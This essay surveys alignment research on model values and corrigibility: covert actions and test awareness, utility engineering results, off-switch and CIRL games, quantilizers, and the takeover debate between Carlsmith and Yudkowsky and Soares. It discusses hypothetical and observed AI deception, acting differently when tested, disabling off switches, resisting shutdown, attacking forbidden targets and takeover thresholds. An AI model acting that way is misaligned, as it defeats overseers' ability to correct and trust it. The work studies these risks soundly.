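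This is good evidence for the idea of a short pointer. A sentence about avoiding harm contains very little information. It works because the model already has a detailed concept of harm. But the model that applies the principle may misinterpret it, and the reward model will then reinforce that misinterpretation.

In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to reduce deception by training OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about written rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests that differed from the training.

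That is a very large improvement, but it is hard to know what the model learned. The researchers found that models often recognized they were being tested and acted covertly less often when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models noticing the test. If so, the rate of covert action could be higher in real use, where a model has less reason to think someone is checking.

### *Utility Engineering*

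A model's choices are also evidence of what it values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

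They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In their version, the utility of each outcome follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ turns the gap between the means into a probability. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The researchers tested each utility function on choices they hadn't used to fit it.

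Larger models were more coherent. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with about 25% if the models had answered at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

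Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and calculated how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to one in another. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

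The calculation can turn a small difference in utility into a large ratio. Mazeika and colleagues used a logarithmic curve for the utility of $N$ lives in country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Suppose $a$ is 1 for both countries and their values of $b$ differ by 2.3. One life in the favoured country is then worth $e^{2.3}$, or about ten, lives in the other. If $a$ were 2 for both, the ratio would be only about three. The direction of a bias is therefore more reliable than its exact size, although even a small bias of this kind is bad.

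Larger models also placed less value on futures in which their preferences had been reversed, especially their strongest preferences. The researchers interpreted this as a decline in corrigibility, but noted that it didn't show that current models resist changes to their values. More reassuringly, larger models also tended to dislike gaining power by force.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest changing a model's preferences directly. They trained one to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, using profiles based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including on new questions. But the training moved the model towards a prediction of what citizens would prefer, so any errors in that prediction could become part of the model's preferences.

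### How coherent the models' preferences really are

A utility function can fit many of a model's choices even if the model's values are not coherent. Ajayi and colleagues designed their ladders to test for coherence. They compared every version on each of 100 ladders with 30 unrelated outcomes, asking each question 20 times. A model that prefers saving a few animals to winning a prize should also prefer saving a whole species to winning the prize. The chance that it chooses the ladder outcome should therefore never fall as that outcome gets better.

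On average, only 59.5% of the models' results met this standard. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, met it 80.1% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped more. It raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%, although it lowered one other model's score, that of GLM-4.5.

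The test is strict because a single small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If each of a ladder's six steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, a model would pass about 61% of the time, close to the average result. But the test is also lenient, because a model that always chose the ladder outcome, however bad, would pass every time. Opus 4.6's choices changed relatively little from one version to the next, which may partly explain its high score.

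The results are therefore compatible with those in *Utility Engineering*. The models' choices generally moved in the right direction, and Ajayi and colleagues could predict many of them from an outcome's position on its ladder. But the choices contained many small contradictions. A developer could ignore most of these when roughly summarizing a model's preferences, but not when predicting what the model will do with a lot of power.

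The contradictions were most common on contested subjects. When models answered without reasoning, they met the standard 68% of the time for outcomes about life and species, but only 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing disagreements in their training data. If so, a model could have learned a lot about human values and still lack a consistent set of its own.

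*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, we would normally expect it to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The paper found more violations of this pattern than noise could explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. A model may have several rankings and switch between them, like the adviser with a different favourite meeting place each day, but nobody has identified what causes the switch.

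Some of a model's apparent preferences may also come from its situation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context reshapes a model's preferences. A utility function measured in a neutral test might therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would behave as a doctor's assistant or a sales agent.

Even consistent preferences may have little effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility functions to seven newer models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. These functions correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing, which strongly supports the original finding. But when the researchers used the resulting rankings in behavioural experiments, they found a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also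 cites earlier work in which models' stated preferences differed substantially from those revealed by their choices.

This makes it harder to use a model's answers as evidence of its motivation. A model that endorses honesty may still deceive someone, and GPT-4o's choices about hypothetical lives don't establish that it would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. Developers also need to observe what models do when they can take actions.

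### Models that go beyond their instructions

Suppose a company asks a model to test the security of its computers and gives it a list of the machines it may attack. In 30% of runs, the model also attacks a machine that isn't on the list.

That result alone wouldn't show whether the model understood the limit, because a model might misread its instructions, lose track of them during a long task, or understand them but not follow them.

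Comparing the model with an older one might not settle the question either. If testers counted only successful attacks, an older model that succeeded in 5% of runs could have attempted attacks just as often as the newer one but failed more.

Barnett's argument makes it seem less likely that the model misread the list of permitted targets, since a model that can discuss difficult moral questions should usually be able to understand such a list. But this is only an inference from its general ability. Testers could check by showing the model each target separately and asking whether attacking that target was allowed. If the model answered correctly 99% of the time and still attacked forbidden targets in 30% of runs, misunderstanding the list would be unlikely to explain most of the attacks. The model could still have lost track of the list during the task, so testers would also need to ask just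 before it acted. If it answered correctly then and attacked anyway, clearer instructions would probably do little to stop it.

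## Aiming at less than the whole of human values

A system that keeps to its list of permitted targets has to understand the list and act on it, but it doesn't have to know what people would value after fifty years of reflection. Some researchers think most useful work requires no more than this, and that alignment gets much easier if designers stop trying to teach a machine everything people care about.

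*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a range of approaches to value learning. At the ambitious end, an AI learns someone's preferences about the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, it could keep pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. At the narrow end, it learns the smaller goals the person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment.

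Suppose Priya asks for help booking a dentist appointment. A narrow learner finds out she prefers mornings and books Tuesday at nine. An ambitious learner might decide that she really wants a long and healthy life, and start arranging for her to move somewhere with cleaner air. Christiano noted that an ambitious system might pursue subgoals very different from the person's own for months or years. If the ambitious learner has misjudged what Priya wants, she may not find out until she has moved, whereas she will notice a mistake in the dentist booking by Tuesday.

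Rohin Shah, in *What is narrow value learning?*, defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. The simplest version imitates what people do. Ambitious value learning is harder partly because people haven't yet developed criteria for judging situations nobody has seen.

The booking assistant still needs some knowledge of Priya's values. It shouldn't cancel her chemotherapy to free up Tuesday morning, even if she never said so. But it can ask her when it is unsure, and a language model can already rank chemotherapy above a check-up in importance.

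A narrow goal can still be dangerous if a system pursues it hard enough. One reader of Shah's essay pointed out that a narrow learner maximizing a reward still has the usual incentives to protect itself. An assistant whose only goal is to make the appointment as certain as possible has a reason to stop Priya from switching it off first.

Christiano expected narrow value learning to make even a superintelligent AI much easier to control. People working with AI assistants could form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so helping them with their short-term goals might be enough. This would leave the hardest questions about values to people, who could use the assistants to think about them for longer.

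### Learning from someone who wants to teach

If a machine simply adopts the values it infers through IRL, it can end up with the wrong goal. A robot that watches someone in the morning and infers that they want coffee would then try to get coffee for itself, which doesn't help the person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore gives the robot the permanent goal of maximizing reward *for the human*.

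They described this as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows the reward function, represented by $\theta$, and the robot starts with only a probability for each possible $\theta$. At each step, both see the state of the world $s$, choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and see what the other did. They receive the same payoff, so both try to maximize:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

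As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The human benefits when the robot understands her, so she has a reason to teach it, which ordinary IRL doesn't allow for.

In their example, a woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple is worth $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more:

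| What she makes | Worth to her | What the robot makes next | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

If she does what is best in the moment, the robot learns that she prefers staples but not that the preference is tiny. If she instead gives up 0.02 to make one of each, the robot learns that she is almost indifferent, and she gains 4.1 later. In simulations of a robot learning to navigate a grid, demonstrations designed to teach also led to better results than those that only collected reward.

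Solving these games takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster method that also drops the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger games solved with this method, the human still chose actions to teach the robot, which still interpreted them as teaching.

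A robot of this kind doesn't need to know anyone's values when it starts. But its designers have to give it a range of possible reward functions that includes the right one, along with a good enough model of how people act.

### When it pays to defer

A robot that is unsure what someone wants may have a reason to let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that can act on its plan at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. The human can then let it go ahead or switch it off.

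Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw away a pile of papers. Throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner if they are rubbish and −20 if they include her only copy of a contract. The robot is 80% sure that they are rubbish, while the owner knows whether they are.

Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks, and the owner always makes the right decision, it clears the papers when they are rubbish and leaves them alone otherwise, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The incentive to defer is therefore 4. In general it is:

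$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

Here $U$ is the plan's true value to the human, and $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if she is rational, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

People make mistakes, though. The last column below assumes that the owner makes the wrong decision 10% of the time:

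| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Switch off | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

With this owner, the robot should stop asking once it is about 95% confident. At 80% confidence, it should stop asking if she errs more than a third of the time. Sometimes not asking is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

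Designers can't solve this by making a robot as unsure as possible. In simulations, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was bigger when it had more actions to choose from.

The game requires little information about human values, because the owner only has to judge whether one plan is better than nothing. She can often do this even if she can't describe what she wants in general. But she has to understand the plan. If a system proposes something far beyond her understanding, she could easily err so often that deferring to her is no longer worthwhile.

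### Once the machine has learned enough

In this model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide.

Suppose, for example, that the household robot can disable the switch and read the papers itself, and that the delay reduces the payoff by 1. It will then make the right decision every time, so this option is worth 8 − 1 = 7, compared with 6.8 for asking an owner who errs 10% of the time.

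Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, is about a machine whose way of learning leads it to the wrong values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is. People notice the problem and try to switch it off, pointing out that they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks them, learns that the answer is red, and no longer has any reason to listen to them.

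A capable AI could also predict that it will learn the colour eventually. It would then have a reason to resist being switched off now, so that it can act on what it learns later. More generally, Taylor and colleagues (2016) consider an alignment solution unsatisfactory in the long run if it depends on a system not knowing something it could discover.

Some uncertainty might never go away, because people's values change or because no evidence could settle every question. This helps less than it might seem to, because an AI that doesn't expect to learn more about which values are right can act on a weighted average of the possibilities. It then behaves like an AI with one fixed utility function.

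Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, disagreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion. He replied that an AI that starts with weak assumptions and gradually learns would still let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original work.

Whether this is right depends on whether those starting assumptions include people's true values. If they do, and the evidence supports those values, the AI ends up wanting what people want. It might stop deferring, but it would rarely need correcting. Suppose instead that the household robot's designers assumed papers have only financial value, and the pile contains letters from the owner's late father. After reading them, the robot is certain they are rubbish. When the owner shouts at it to stop, it concludes that she has made a mistake.

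Russell also thought critics underrated the progress made by asking a machine to *find* human values. He compared this to writing an algorithm for the square root of a trillion-digit number, which solves a problem people can't solve in their heads rather than just moving it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress, but replied that a flawed rule for learning values doesn't make the machine any easier to shut down.

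I think Yudkowsky is right about what uncertainty can't do.

 

Uncertainty therefore gives a machine a good reason to accept correction while it is learning, but it is a poor safeguard against errors in how the machine learns. To guard against those errors, designers would need to include the right values among the possibilities the machine considers from the start, which brings back much of the original problem.

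### When the programmers have made a mistake

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses small games to show how an ordinary programming error can remove a robot's incentive to defer to a human. In one game, the robot can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. The human knows which case she is in. The robot's reward function also has a 10% chance of containing a plus sign where there should be a minus. A robot with this error values the −50 outcome at +54, so it follows the risky plan whatever the human says.

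The disaster happens 5% of the time, so the human loses an average of 2.5 from it. Even with the best possible advice, she expects to lose about 1 by using the robot. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by carrying on.

Suppose the designers instead wire the switch so that the robot has to stop. The human can then recommend the safe plan and press the switch if the robot starts on the risky one. She gets 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9.

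This works until the robot finds a way to avoid the switch. Carey considered two ways to remove its reason for doing so:

- The designers could give it a large reward for shutting down. But then it shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gets nothing.
- They could give it the same reward for shutting down as it expects from carrying on. If avoiding the switch costs a little, it leaves the switch alone. If it can gain even slightly by using the switch's parts for something else, it avoids the switch and the disaster returns.

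*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another approach, in which an agent behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt or modify it. Some common learning algorithms already do this. Such an agent has no reason to prevent its off switch from being used, or to keep the switch working.

Proofs that cooperative IRL systems respect shutdown requests need strong conditions. *Human Control* (2023) gives one set of conditions, which includes that the human never asks for shutdown when the robot's behavior is better than shutting down, and that the robot knows what the human has observed. Carey's games show why designers might want a safeguard that depends on fewer assumptions. He recommended a small, simple module that could override the rest of the system and whose code people could rigorously verify. The system would also need a slight incentive to keep the module.

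This module would need almost no information about human values, since it only has to recognize a shutdown command. The person giving the command judges what counts as harm. As in the off-switch game, this works only if that person notices the harm in time.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Designers can also limit how hard a system optimizes. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which starts with a distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the plans a human employee might suggest. It ranks these by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, instead of looking for the highest-scoring action possible. With $q$ set at 1%, it picks from the best 1% of the plans that employees would suggest.

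No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the original distribution. So for any cost $c$ that is never negative:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \leq \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[c]$$

This is true even if the designers don't know what the costs are. Suppose one in 100,000 plans from a company's employees would cause £10 million of damage in a way that the scoring system can't detect. Choosing a plan at random then has an expected cost of £100. Suppose also that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100:

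| How the system chooses | Average score | Limit on expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 50 | £100 |
| From the top 10% | 95 | £1,000 |
| From the top 1% | 99.5 | £10,000 |
| From the top 0.1% | 99.95 | £100,000 |
| The highest-scoring plan | 100 | £10 million |

Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% adds 4.5 points to the score and multiplies the possible damage by ten. Going on to the top 0.1% adds only 0.45 points for another tenfold increase. These limits on damage are worst cases, which apply when all the damaging plans have very high scores.

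The same cap would prevent the failure that Kwa and colleagues found in the usual penalty for divergence. In the earlier example, a model could give one-in-a-million answers 1% of the time without a large penalty, but a quantilizer choosing from the top 1% could give them at most 0.01% of the time.

However, the cap limits how much good a quantilizer can do. If only one in a billion human plans would cure a disease, a quantilizer choosing from the top 1% has at most a one in 10 million chance of picking one. The cap also applies only to a single choice. If a system separately picks each of ten steps from its top 10%, a harmful sequence of steps could become up to ten billion times as likely. The system can avoid this by choosing a whole plan at once, but it needs a trusted distribution of whole plans.

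The designers don't have to write down what people value, because the original distribution already reflects it. Employees rarely suggest poisoning a competitor's customers, so such plans stay rare. The bound offers much less protection if the distribution comes from a model that imitates employees badly, or from employees who do suggest such plans.

Like the limit on capability that Marklund and colleagues studied, a quantilizer's $q$ works well only if designers set it correctly. A company whose competitors use maximizers will be tempted to set $q$ too low.

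### Following instructions safely

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training. They think the outcome such a system most wanted would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent system would be able to bring it about.

Carlsmith replied in a 2025 essay that this argument concerns the wrong kind of AI. He grants that long-term goals are fragile, but he thinks developers should build systems that follow instructions and do not resist shutdown, seize power or otherwise go rogue. He points out that even an AI with perfect long-term values would probably take control from people if it easily could, because it could then do more good.

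Following instructions safely depends on motives about actions rather than outcomes. An AI that simply rejects lying would tell the truth today even if this led it to tell five lies later, whereas an AI that wanted as few lies as possible might lie today to prevent those five. Similarly, Carlsmith wants an AI to consider whether an action follows its instructions. Such an AI would accept an order to shut down, even though it couldn't follow instructions afterwards.

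He thinks these motives can tolerate more error. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs in some unusual cases. If it tried to fill the universe with schmonesty, those differences could matter enormously. But if it only uses the concept to reject dishonest actions, it can behave well as long as the two concepts agree about the actions it considers. He compares this to a program that can reliably classify new photos of cats even if the image it rates as the *most* catlike looks nothing like a cat.

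The strength of the motive can also be slightly wrong. Suppose an AI values doing its normal work at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and its aversion to going rogue subtracts 30 from any attempt. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If training makes the aversion 10% weaker, the threshold falls to 87%, which makes no difference to an AI with a 20% chance of success. But if the chance is 99%, the designers would need an aversion above 39 to deter it.

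That last case is close to how Yudkowsky and Soares see the problem. They expect that a superintelligence could take over easily, and they argue that if an AI has many complicated preferences, at least one will probably be open-ended, so the AI can always do slightly better with more resources. Carlsmith answers that an AI with a reason to want power won't necessarily seek it, particularly if people have restricted its options and takeover is difficult.

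He agrees that motives about actions have problems of their own. An AI with a long-term task and a rule against lying might look for a way to take over without lying. The more ways it has to take over, the less each prohibition helps. He thinks making the rules absolute isn't a good answer, because an AI that can never risk breaking a rule may be too cautious to do anything useful.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the AI's task. "Non-Archimedean" utilities violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, so one consideration can outweigh any amount of another. A system could then put obeying a stop command ahead of any gain from finishing its work. Carlsmith's worry about absolute rules applies if this priority also makes the system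 avoid every tiny risk of disobeying later.

### Whether obedience is fragile too

Carlsmith's strongest criticism of the book is that an AI with strange drives will behave strangely in *some* situations, but it may never face those situations, and the strange behaviour may not be an attempt to seize power. He thinks that there are arguments for the fragility of value, but that nobody has made a comparable case for the fragility of corrigibility. Making that case would require explaining why a small change in an AI's motives that doesn't affect its behaviour in training would probably lead to catastrophe later.

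Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations very unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. They compare this to people's evolved tastes leading them to ice cream, which nobody could easily have predicted from the food their ancestors ate. Yudkowsky has also said that the book puts less weight on the old fragility argument because current technology can't get that close to human values.

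Carlsmith thinks developers could make this jump much smaller. They could increase an AI's abilities while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. This doesn't help if the AI behaves well only because it expects to be tested, a possibility he considers a serious danger. He is writing mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes could help people make later ones safe. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that relying on strange drives to restrain a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

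The existing evidence doesn't settle this. In 2025 Carlsmith thought AI systems' good behaviour had carried over fairly well to new situations, and argued that people who learn from the failures should learn from the successes too. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour, so a model's stated commitment to following instructions may not restrain it.

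An AI that follows instructions still needs to understand a great deal about people. If a hospital tells it to cut costs without harming patients, it has to know that longer waits can be harmful, that some patients won't complain, and that the hospital doesn't want it to falsify waiting times. A language model may already have the concepts it needs, so the main difficulty is getting it to act on them reliably.

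However, it doesn't have to settle everything people disagree about. If the town council tells it to build the swimming pool, it needs to know what makes a pool safe and what price the residents would consider reasonable, but it doesn't need to work out whether Anna should have had her park.
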